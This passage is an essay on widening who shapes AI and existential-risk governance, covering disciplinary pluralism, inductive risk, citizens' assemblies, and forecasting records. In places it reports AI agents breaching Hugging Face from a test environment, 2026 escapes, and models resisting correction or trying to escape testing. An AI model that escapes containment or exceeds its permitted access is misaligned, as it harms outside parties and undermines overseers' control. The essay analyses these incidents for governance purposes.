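The two parts of Cremer and Kemp's conclusion therefore address different problems. Recruiting anthropologists and engineers may improve the field's knowledge, but unelected specialists would still make the decisions. The recommendations would have a better mandate if citizens judged them, although this alone would not correct a faulty model of risk. Cremer and Kemp think that democratic procedures also produce better answers, partly because of formal results about diverse groups. A reader who doubts those results can still accept either part of the conclusion.

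### Is an unrepresentative field a problem?

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, argued that a small field does not need to represent everyone, because people with different values can divide up the work. Those who care unusually strongly about the far future will be over-represented in the study of existential risk, while people with other priorities lead in education, medicine or the arts. Each group then has the most influence where it cares most, and all of them may prefer this to an equal share of every field. Similarly, few people would be troubled that vegetarians are over-represented among animal welfare researchers.

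This is a good defence of an unrepresentative research field, but it is less convincing when the field's recommendations impose large burdens on people outside it. If longtermists persuaded governments to monitor everybody in order to prevent a catastrophe, people who put more weight on privacy would lose a great deal, and being well represented in medicine would not compensate them. The critic also answered this objection, arguing that policymaking in a democracy brings in many other groups before any recommendation takes effect.

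That may be true of a surveillance law, but it is much less true of AI releases, which frontier labs decide on themselves. When the people who study a risk also make the decision, or advise the only people who do, nobody else corrects for their values. The division of labour works only if a wider group makes the decisions.

### The statement on pluralism and its critics

In May 2023, researchers met at a workshop that the Oxford and Cambridge centres had organised on pluralism in the field. Three months later, eighteen of them signed a statement, of which Gideon Futerman was the principal author. Futerman, Beard and colleagues (2023), in *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, gave four reasons for wanting a wider range of methods, values and people:

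- The evidence is so sparse that it cannot decisively favour one approach, so researchers should hedge their bets.
- Disagreement can lead to ideas that nobody would have had alone.
- Reducing risk is often a political task, which a broad coalition may find easier.
- Nobody can be certain which ethical theory is right.

The signatories wanted more work from political science, anthropology, archaeology, sociology, and peace and conflict studies. They also wanted to spread the power to support research across the community instead of leaving it to a few funders. They admitted that this would take time and money, cause more conflict, and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) issued its own statement in favour of pluralism.

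*Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* got a cooler reception on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a user called quinn objected to "applause-lighting pluralism", meaning praise for diversity that commits nobody to anything. Quinn wanted the signatories to list which views deserved more attention and which deserved to stay marginal. Futerman conceded that the statement was vague and explained that people who disagreed about a great deal had to be able to sign it. Pressed for an example, he guessed that researchers would have considered pausing the development of general AI much earlier if the field had been discussing AI alongside geoengineering, where people already argued about whether to develop a technology at all. Nobody can test that guess, but it describes the kind of specific benefit that is missing from the statement.

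Another user, Larks, called the field overwhelmingly left-wing and asked how it might attract conservatives. Futerman did not want to reduce political diversity to party politics, but he suggested developing an approach to existential risk based on the ideas of Edmund Burke, an eighteenth-century thinker many conservatives admire. Larks's question is a fair test of whether people who call for diversity are sincere, because a panel drawn from ten university departments may still contain hardly anyone who votes differently from the rest.

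Oscar Delaney was glad that the statement existed, but he worried that a funder who chooses researchers by more criteria can do less well on each one. A search for people from under-represented backgrounds, for example, may mean selecting less strongly for mathematical ability or clear writing. Futerman replied that the existing criteria were not selecting the most useful work anyway. As one alternative, he suggested a lottery among all proposals that reached a certain standard.

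John Halstead, a researcher who has written about climate change, found a tension between respect for expertise and radical democracy. If most people rejected climate science and wanted to repeal every climate policy, a radical democrat would have to accept this, while anyone who trusted peer-reviewed research would have to object. Futerman admitted that he had not resolved this tension. He added that he was unsure whether anyone could be an expert on existential risk, since no existential catastrophe has ever happened.

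Letting scientists settle the facts and voters decide what to do about them solves only part of Halstead's problem, because voters who reject the science may still choose a policy that fails by their own standards.

### A wider idea of AI safety

Similar arguments have since appeared in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to treating the field mainly as a project to prevent existential catastrophe. They think this view may put off researchers who have other reasons for working on safety, mislead the public about what the work involves, and make people who doubt the existential risk resist safety measures in general.

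To find out what safety researchers study, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of academic papers for work that combined terms for AI with variants of "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading titles and abstracts, and then full texts, they kept 383, about one in seven.

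They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data, which can make a system unreliable. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system resisting correction or altering its own code. Other papers covered deliberate attacks on AI systems, systems that learn by trying dangerous actions, and the difficulty of monitoring what a system is doing.

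The review shows that much peer-reviewed safety research has little to do with extinction. But the proportions depend heavily on the search. The search term "robust" brought in many papers about noisy data, and the focus on peer review left out most preprints and all of the online forums where people discuss existential risk at length. The review is also better evidence of the variety of problems than of the variety of disciplines. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms appeared together, the largest of the four clusters concerned people and society, but the other three were technical. The search closed nearly three years before the escapes of 2026, so it cannot show how much attention researchers now give to AI agents that act on their own.

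Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers who share this goal often disagree about what it means, and that choosing it involves values which its supporters tend to present as neutral. They recommend pursuing several more specific goals and letting more disciplines and communities help choose them. If general systems turn out to be useful for many specific purposes, as a lab could reply, that would be a reason to think the goal productive, but it wouldn't justify leaving the choice of goal to AI researchers.

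Policymakers face the same problem when they decide whom to consult. The guests at a series of closed forums on AI that the US Senate began in September 2023 included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, as well as union and civil-rights leaders. Two months later, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, the historian Margaret O'Mara and the economist Daron Acemoglu testified at a Senate committee hearing on the philosophy and history of AI. But the companies that signed the White House accord three years later had helped to decide who would check their work, and no philosopher or historian had a comparable role.

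### Four specialists and one incident

Quinn's demand for specifics is easier to meet with a particular case, such as the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Four specialists investigating it would ask quite different questions.

A machine-learning researcher would want to know why the agents did it. Perhaps their training had rewarded them for finishing a task by any available means, or perhaps they failed to distinguish a real company from part of the exercise. She would read the records of the agents' actions, then repeat the test in a sealed environment with different instructions and different models. If the behaviour kept recurring, she would try to fix it by changing the training.

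A security engineer would assume that some agent will eventually try something like this, whatever its training. He would ask what the agents could reach from the test environment, how long anyone took to notice, and who could have shut them down. He would also examine the defences at Hugging Face, because a human attacker might use the same weakness. He would probably recommend stricter isolation and better alarms, which could work even if nobody ever explained the agents' behaviour.

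An accident investigator would look at the months before the test. She would ask who received the staff's warnings about cybersecurity, how they responded, and whether earlier near misses had made people more careful or more relaxed. She might conclude that a better-designed test environment would not have helped for long, because people in a hurry would have found reasons to bypass it.

A lawyer would ask who was responsible. American computer-crime law generally applies only when someone gains access intentionally, which is hard to establish when no person chose the target. A negligence claim might be easier, and the staff warnings would be important evidence because they could show that the company should have foreseen the danger. The lawyer would also ask which records the company must keep and whom it had to notify.

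Their advice may conflict. The researcher wants to reproduce the behaviour, while the engineer would rather nobody ran those agents again until the environment is secure. The investigator needs employees to speak frankly about their mistakes, but the company's lawyer may advise them to say as little as possible. In aviation, American law partly resolves that last conflict by keeping the official accident board's reports out of civil suits for damages. Lawyers can still pursue the airline, but people have less reason to hide things from the board.

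However, the staff who raised the alarm lacked the authority to make executives slow down, which complicates using the incident as evidence for adding disciplines. A lab that hired an accident investigator and a sociologist but gave them no more authority would probably have ignored them too.

### Experts outside their own fields

Inviting more disciplines also gives people more chances to speak confidently about subjects they do not understand. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) called this "epistemic trespassing" in a paper of that name. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, although controlled trials did not support him. Trespassers may lack the relevant evidence or the skill to interpret it, and success in their own field can make this hard for them to notice.

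Ballantyne's warning applies to insiders as much as to newcomers. Many of the hardest questions about AI, such as whether a model will increase fraud, are what he calls hybridised questions, which require evidence or skills from more than one field. Machine-learning engineers who answer that question alone have to trespass on criminology and finance, and a criminologist working alone would also have to trespass on other fields.

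A mixed group can avoid some of this, but only if its members do not all vote on everything. If an engineer, a lawyer and a sociologist vote on whether a model will repeat a dangerous behaviour, the lawyer and sociologist can outvote the engineer despite knowing less about the question. It would be better for the engineer to give an estimate and for the others to question it. The lawyer may not be able to judge her statistics, but he can ask whether she tested the version of the model that the company intends to sell. Sometimes a skill transfers between fields. An aviation accident investigator with no expertise in neural networks may still recognise when a company is ignoring its safety department.

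### Who puts the answers together

Even if every specialist stays within her field, somebody has to combine the results. Suppose a machine-learning researcher thinks a new model has a 10 per cent chance of trying to escape its test environment. A security engineer puts the chance that an attempt succeeds at 20 per cent, and an expert on infrastructure thinks 5 per cent of successful escapes would do severe harm. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.1 per cent risk of severe harm.

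But the engineer may have been thinking of an average model, and a model that tries to escape is likely to be unusually good at hacking. If such a model would succeed 60 per cent of the time, the risk is 0.3 per cent, three times as high. The error comes from combining estimates that refer to different situations, even though none of the specialists made a mistake in her own subject. Finding the error takes someone who understands all three subjects moderately well.

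The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to discuss a field competently without being able to practise it. A good chair or editor of a broad panel needs this ability in several fields. Few people have it, so the panel may end up depending on one or two people to write its summary. Those people can shape the conclusion by choosing which disagreements to mention, so a panel meant to replace a small group may still leave the judgment to a few people.

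There are ways to limit the power of a few experts. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission chaired by a lawyer, William Rogers, with members who included astronauts, engineers and the physicist Richard Feynman. It reported within about four months. Feynman thought that NASA's managers had badly misjudged the shuttle's reliability, and the commission published his views in a separate appendix. He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The most important fact about those figures was the gap between engineers and managers, which an average would have hidden.

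The Challenger commission had no sociologist. Ten years later, the sociologist Diane Vaughan re-examined the evidence in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The commission had described a flawed decision in which warnings failed to reach the people at the top. Vaughan argued that NASA's staff had mostly followed their own rules. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, they had accepted a little more damage as normal, until the launch seemed reasonable to people who were trying to be careful.

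## The case for giving the public a say

An engineer can measure the damage to a space shuttle's seals, but she can't decide from the measurement alone how much damage is acceptable when seven people are about to fly. Supporters of public participation think many decisions about AI are like this. Their argument starts with how scientists test a claim, well before anyone makes policy.

### How much proof is enough

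In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists make moral judgements even when they only test hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. Rudner thought that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who certifies that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison needs to be much surer than someone who passes a batch of belt buckles. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that way.

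This is the problem of inductive risk. One reply is that scientists should report the probability and let somebody else decide what to do. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 5 per cent is the right figure, so she has to make the same kind of decision again. His answer is not fully convincing, because she could report a range and say how unsure she is.

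Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a stronger answer. Before scientists report anything, they choose a method, classify doubtful data and interpret the results, and a mistake in any of these choices can hurt people. Policymakers usually don't hear about these choices. Her examples come from research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, in which scientists compare cancer rates in exposed and unexposed animals. If they require a large difference before they blame the chemical, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. A laxer standard has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors, they need a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

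Testers of AI models face the same choice. Suppose a lab gives each new model 20 attempts to break into a copy of a hospital's network, and that a dangerous model would succeed in 30 per cent of attempts and an acceptable one in 10 per cent. If the lab holds back any model that succeeds at least four times, it will miss about 11 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly hold back 13 per cent of the acceptable ones. If it lowers the threshold to three, it will miss fewer than 4 per cent of the dangerous models but wrongly hold back 32 per cent of the acceptable ones. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 20, both error rates fall to about 1 per cent or less, but a lab in a hurry may not run 100. A tester who settles on four successes out of 20 has decided how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed danger, and an executive who reads "passed" in the tester's report may not know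 that the tester made that decision.

### Agreeing on the odds

A simple rule shows where values enter the later decision. The rule is to restrict the model if p × L > C, where p is the chance of harm, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is the loss from restricting the model.

Suppose two legislators accept the testers' estimate that p is 5 per cent. One thinks the loss would be 10 times the cost of restriction, so p × L is half of C and she votes to allow the release. The other thinks the loss would be 100 times the cost, so p × L is five times C and he votes to restrict it. She would vote to restrict only if p rose above 10 per cent, and he would vote to allow only if p fell below 1 per cent. If the testers disagreed over whether p was 2 or 8 per cent, neither legislator's vote would change.

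Expertise about p is therefore not enough to determine L or C. Other experts can help with those. A hospital manager can estimate how many operations a cyber-attack would delay, and an economist can estimate what a company would lose by waiting six months. But somebody still has to decide how many delayed operations are as bad as six months without a useful product, and neither expert has special authority on that question.

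The rule is also crude. It assumes that a restriction removes the danger completely, so if the restriction would only halve the danger, the legislators should compare C with half of p × L. It also adds up everybody's losses regardless of who bears them, which matters a great deal when a company makes the decision. Suppose the loss to society is 100 times C, but the lab would bear only 5 per cent of that loss and all of the cost of restriction. A lab that counted only its own losses would put L at five times C. With p at 5 per cent, p × L would be a quarter of C, so the lab would release the model.

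One way to correct this is to give a say to the people who bear the other 95 per cent. Another is to make the lab pay for the harm it causes, which needs no public deliberation. Liability probably works well for moderate harms, but a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, and no court could award damages after human extinction.

A moral argument also supports giving the public a say. A surgeon knows the odds of an operation better than her patient does, but the patient decides whether to have it because it is his body. The comparison is imperfect because a patient can refuse surgery without affecting anyone else. Nobody can individually opt out of the risk that a model shuts down the power grid, so people must either decide about that risk together or have somebody decide for them.

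### Altman's remark and Austin's criteria

When Sam Altman said that the world should accept "some bad things happening", he was giving a view about L and C. Austin notes that he was explaining how OpenAI's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's. The two companies' leaders presumably know many of the same things about their models, so their approaches may differ partly because their values do. Austin uses the remark to show that a private citizen is making a trade on behalf of people who would refuse it if asked. Her point that he is unelected would apply equally to a very cautious chief executive, who would have no better mandate to deny people a useful technology.

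Austin argues that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. In her view, a few officials have substituted their preferences for the public's, they meet with executives in private, and they do not answer politically for the results. She thinks the White House accord, which nobody in Congress voted for, looks like a soft exemption from antitrust law because it lets the companies meet to set safety standards. But the administration could still threaten to enforce the law if the companies coordinated on something it disliked, such as slowing down.

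The three criteria can conflict. Publishing the cryptographic attacks of 2026 would have been transparent but very dangerous, so a sensible standard would require officials to publish their rules and reasons but let them withhold some technical details. Choosing people by lot can make a body representative, but its members never face re-election, so voters cannot remove them for deciding badly.

### Jasanoff's four questions

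The rule p × L > C covers only the harms that somebody thought to include. Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, calls predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis "technologies of hubris". She would keep these methods, but she argues that they make analysts overconfident, make value judgements look objective, and work badly for anything outside their starting assumptions. Toxicologists, for example, kept refining their tests while assuming that people are exposed to one chemical at a time.

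She wants governments to add "technologies of humility", meaning habits and procedures for dealing with what nobody can predict or control. They would address four subjects: framing (what is the purpose?), vulnerability (who will be hurt?), distribution (who benefits?) and learning (how can we know?). Their contribution is easiest to see in a single decision, such as whether a lab should release an AI agent that pays people's bills and moves money between their accounts.

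The lab's security team would probably base the decision on whether a thief could hijack the agent. That is worth asking, but the team would be treating the agent as a single program working alone, much as the toxicologists treated chemicals. If ten million customers use the same agent, it might move all their savings out of the same bank on the same afternoon. Customers might also question the agent's purpose, perhaps because they would rather get a reminder about the gas bill and pay it themselves.

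An average loss of £40 per mistaken payment is a poor guide to who is vulnerable. A customer with savings may not notice it. Someone with £30 in her account could miss the rent, and someone whose partner controls the household's phones could lose access to her own money. Jasanoff thinks people should help analyse their own vulnerability, because statistical groupings leave out things like personal history and social ties.

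The gains and losses may also fall on different people. The lab earns fees and the banks save on staff, while customers who never use the agent may lose their local branch. Jasanoff would raise this during design, when the lab could still change the product. She complains that ethics committees often come in at the end to reassure the public.

Learning from errors is harder than logging them, because people can interpret the same failure differently. If a pensioner's money goes missing, the lab may conclude that she approved the payment, while she may say she pressed a button she didn't understand. A lab that classifies such cases on its own will probably blame many of them on users. It could instead share the complaints it receives with customers' groups and agree with them, before the release, on a date to review the complaints together.

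Jasanoff also has doubts about participation. People may lack the knowledge or money to use a formal procedure, and they may be invited only after the real choice has been made. Openness can make a controversy worse, because each side uses the published data to attack the other. She expects her four questions to lead to better discussions, but she admits their effect is untested.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

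*Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, describes the best-known case of lay people correcting official scientists. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Its scientists expected the contamination to fall quickly and the ban to last about three weeks, but it remained in force on some Cumbrian farms until 2012.

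The scientists had relied on what they knew about clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. But the upland soils were acid and peaty, and the caesium kept passing into the grass and then into the sheep.

Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they knew things the officials had overlooked. Officials advised them to keep their sheep longer on the valley grass, which was less contaminated. The farmers replied that there was too little of it and that using it up would leave them short of feed later. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would do badly in enclosures, and that this would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned these experiments.

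The case for public involvement is weaker here than people sometimes suggest, because the farmers were not experts on caesium in peat either. A soil scientist who knew the uplands would have been the right person to correct the three-week forecast. The farmers could correct the advice about grazing and the design of the experiment, but officials could have learned those corrections by listening to them, without giving them a vote.

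Many people have similar knowledge about AI. A nurse may know that her colleagues click through every warning on a busy ward, so a model that is safe only when staff check its answers will not be safe there. A benefits adviser may know which claimants give up when a chatbot misunderstands them. A lab is unlikely to learn either of these things by testing the model. But the farmers had watched sheep for decades, and nobody has comparable experience of AI agents that escape from test environments, let alone of more capable future systems.

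Wynne's study also does little to support choosing people by lot. A hundred randomly chosen Britons would almost certainly have included no Cumbrian hill farmers. Officials who want local knowledge have to look for the people who have it. A random group is more useful for deciding how to weigh the interests of farmers against those of people who eat lamb.

### An assembly on the pace of frontier AI

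Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, want ordinary people to help decide how fast AI develops. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), they and Andrew Sorota argued for choosing citizens by lot to govern AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang proposed a global citizens' assembly, independent of both the labs and national governments. Its members would be chosen by lot to mirror the world's population, and they would hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

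Eleven days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower progress and promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to his company's systems, much like an employee's. Altman made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang doubt that this will stop the race. Each lab fears its rivals, and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. American labs and officials justify the race between labs by arguing that China will win if they slow down.

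#### Why a stag hunt

Many people describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter takes it only if he expects the others to leave.

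Suppose two labs can each hold to a safe pace or race, and a lab scores the outcomes like this, with higher numbers better:

| | Rival holds to the pace | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds to the pace | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

The lab should hold to the pace if it expects its rival to do so, because 4 is better than 3, and race if it expects its rival to race. With these numbers, it should hold to the pace whenever it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Good evidence about what the rival is doing could therefore be enough to end the race, without a world government to punish anyone.

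But if the 3 were a 5, the lab would do better by racing whatever its rival did. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and proof that the rival was holding back would not change the lab's choice. Landemore and Tang assume a stag hunt because they think both labs gain more by slowing down together than either could by getting ahead for a while, since the race could ruin even the winner. People who think ruin is unlikely and a lead is very valuable will disagree. President Trump seems to be one of them, since he told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

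Tang's own comparison with the ozone layer also suggests that evidence may not be enough. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) argues that companies replaced the chemicals destroying the ozone layer only once the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, set a date for ending their use. The deadline was binding, and the treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

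#### What the assembly adds

Landemore and Tang think the labs and governments need verification and a witness they all believe, and the assembly is meant to be that witness. Outside evaluators could provide the verification by inspecting the labs' systems. But the labs bring in these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival lab has little reason to trust the verdict, and a rival government has even less.

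The assembly's members could not check a training run themselves, so they would depend on the evaluators for the facts. Beijing might not trust a thousand strangers more than inspectors it had helped to choose. The United States and Russia verified cuts in nuclear weapons by inspecting each other's bases, without a citizens' assembly. The assembly therefore seems more useful for deciding what pace is safe, since inspectors can report whether a lab has kept to a limit but have no special authority to say what the limit should be.

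Setting a pace would still allow some AI tools to speed up. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), a record of remarks to a Japanese television programme, Tang compares AI tools to vehicles that range from bicycles to rockets. She would let translation software speed up and move computing power to it from the systems people understand least.

A month before the joint proposal, Landemore had set out practical steps for a wider public process in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She proposes three stages. First, the companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and would produce a draft within months. People would then discuss and revise the draft together online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global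 assembly that could approve, change or replace the text. She wants the United Nations to convene the global assembly so that the companies do not own the process.

### Objections to a public role

#### The public may be wrong about the facts

An assembly may choose badly because it believes something false about AI. This matters most if it votes directly on whether to release a model. If its members think the chance of disaster is 20 per cent when good testers put it at 0.1 per cent, they may needlessly ban a useful product. Their mistake about the odds does much less damage if they instead say in advance what chance of disaster they would tolerate, and the testers then apply that limit.

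*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a similar division for emergencies. An assembly would meet beforehand to set the limits within which officials could act quickly. It could review afterwards whether they had acted legitimately.

This answer is good but incomplete. How much risk people will tolerate depends on how bad they think the harm would be, and they may be wrong about that too. The testers' estimate also contains value judgements of the kind Douglas describes. Rudner proposed that scientists be precise about such judgements, which here would mean the testers telling the assembly why four successful break-ins count as failure and three do not.

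#### No assembly can represent the world

A global assembly of a thousand people drawn at random would include about 170 from China, 42 from the United States and, on average, fewer than one from New Zealand. Most of the best-known AI labs are American, and American voters may see no reason to accept the assembly's conclusions. Many assemblies are even smaller. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that they have usually had tens or hundreds of members, and suggests that AI tools could help far more people take part.

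Landemore concedes that a consultation run through chatbots would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion rather than discarding the constitutions. But in many countries that correction took more than a century. If a decision about AI leads to an irreversible disaster, the people left out will not get a chance to correct it.

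She also admits that chatbots are not neutral. The Economist compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Her second and third stages are supposed to bring human arguments back into the process.

Some supporters of public deliberation would work on a smaller scale. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues for local and regional engagement on AI. One option in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) is a network of local dialogues that follow a common plan and contribute to a global report. These would be easier to organise, but a town cannot set the pace of frontier AI. Still, even a badly balanced assembly would be more representative than the present arrangement, in which a few executives and officials decide for everyone.

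#### Majorities may impose risks on minorities

Suppose 100 residents vote on an AI system for checking welfare claims. It would save 90 of them £10 each in taxes and wrongly cut off the other ten, who would lose £200 each. The total loss of £2,000 is more than twice the £900 saved, but if everyone votes in their own interest, the system wins by 90 votes to 10. If the ten stood to lose only £60 each, the system would also pass a cost-benefit test, although it would still be unfair to them.

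Deliberation may help, because some of the 90 might change their minds after hearing from people who had lost their income. But it should not be the only safeguard. Courts can enforce rights that no vote can remove, and a law can require the winners to compensate the losers. Landemore would also report the results of her consultation by region, so that a global average would not hide a preference common in Africa or India.

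Giving every minority a veto would go too far, because a region that gained from a dangerous system could then stop everyone else from restricting it. Small groups of experts can also impose risks on minorities, and on majorities.

#### Governments may ignore the result

Landemore does not expect her global document to bind anyone in court. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments break every day but which campaigners have used for decades to put pressure on them. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or to chips. But governments and companies control both, so this penalty works only if enough of them already support the process.

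The United States looks unlikely to heed an assembly in which Americans hold 4 per cent of the seats, since its government can disregard even its own voters. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Trump said in China that his country opposes "anything to control" the technology. His administration has rejected a slowdown even though, according to Hendrix, majorities in five national polls in 2026 thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

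Supporters can try to get official bodies to hear from an assembly. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, and has sent the United Nations recommendations for its next global dialogue on the subject. Supporters can also go directly to the companies, as Landemore does in asking the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to pay for a consultation.

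Companies sometimes give in to public pressure even when governments don't force them to. Jasanoff describes a small group's campaign against Monsanto, which was reportedly about to acquire a technique for making crops produce sterile seeds, so that farmers could not replant them. The group named it the "Terminator" gene, found allies around the world and forced the company to back down. But the technique was still years from the market and Monsanto had many other products to sell, whereas a frontier AI lab that agreed to slow down would be holding back its main business.

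## How well experts have judged AI so far

People who want to involve more people in AI decisions usually assume that insiders do not have all the answers. If a few researchers could reliably predict what the next models will do and how much harm will follow, there would be much less reason to consult economists and accident investigators, though outsiders would still have a claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. Insiders and others have now made enough predictions about AI to test part of that assumption.

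### Building without understanding

Helen Toner is an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until late 2023. In her TED talk *How to Govern AI* (Toner, 2024), she said that non-experts often tell her they don't understand AI, while experts tell her, "I don't understand AI, and neither does anyone else."

Toner's point was that engineers know a great deal about how to build and run a neural network, the main kind of AI system today, but can't yet explain how it works inside. A network can contain as many as trillions of numbers that it adds and multiplies together, and engineers have no good way yet of working out what all those numbers are doing. Experts also disagree about what they are trying to build, because they have very different ideas of what intelligence is. When the Wright brothers were trying to make an aeroplane, everyone knew what it meant to fly. Toner concludes that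 people outside the industry should not let the technology or its makers intimidate them.

This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know exactly why a model behaves as it does, but a weaker reason to distrust predictions, because people can often predict what something will do without knowing how it works. Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. Likewise, a lab may correctly predict that its next, larger model will write better software without knowing why. To find out whether insiders can do this, somebody has to compare their forecasts with what happened.

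### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made that comparison for politics. In the 1980s he noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected forecasts from 284 specialists over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average they did only a little better than random guessing, and worse than simple rules such as assuming recent trends would continue. They were hardly more accurate inside their own specialities than outside them. They easily beat a group of undergraduates, so some knowledge helped, but additional expertise made little difference.

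In later tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions, mostly over a year or two. Many had no special expertise in the subjects they forecast.

AI engineers might do better than Tetlock's analysts because they can test many of their expectations within days. But studying the cold war can't show whether they do.

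### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute put the same questions about threats to humanity to 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for explanations that helped other people to forecast better.

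The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for questions about dates after 2030 they rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, but that may not mean the lower estimates are better. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Institute, points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. They may have known each other's habits, since they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

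In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, about an eighth as much. The tournament counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median estimates were 12 per cent and 2.13 per cent respectively. Only about thirty AI experts answered these questions.

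The two groups had about four months to persuade each other, with money at stake, and hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

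Neither group was a fair sample of its profession. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out. The experts' figure of 3 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

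#### Scoring the near-term questions

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
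| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave these outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. The experts were clearly less wrong, but they too gave each outcome less than a 50 per cent chance.

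Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a rule that continued the current trend.

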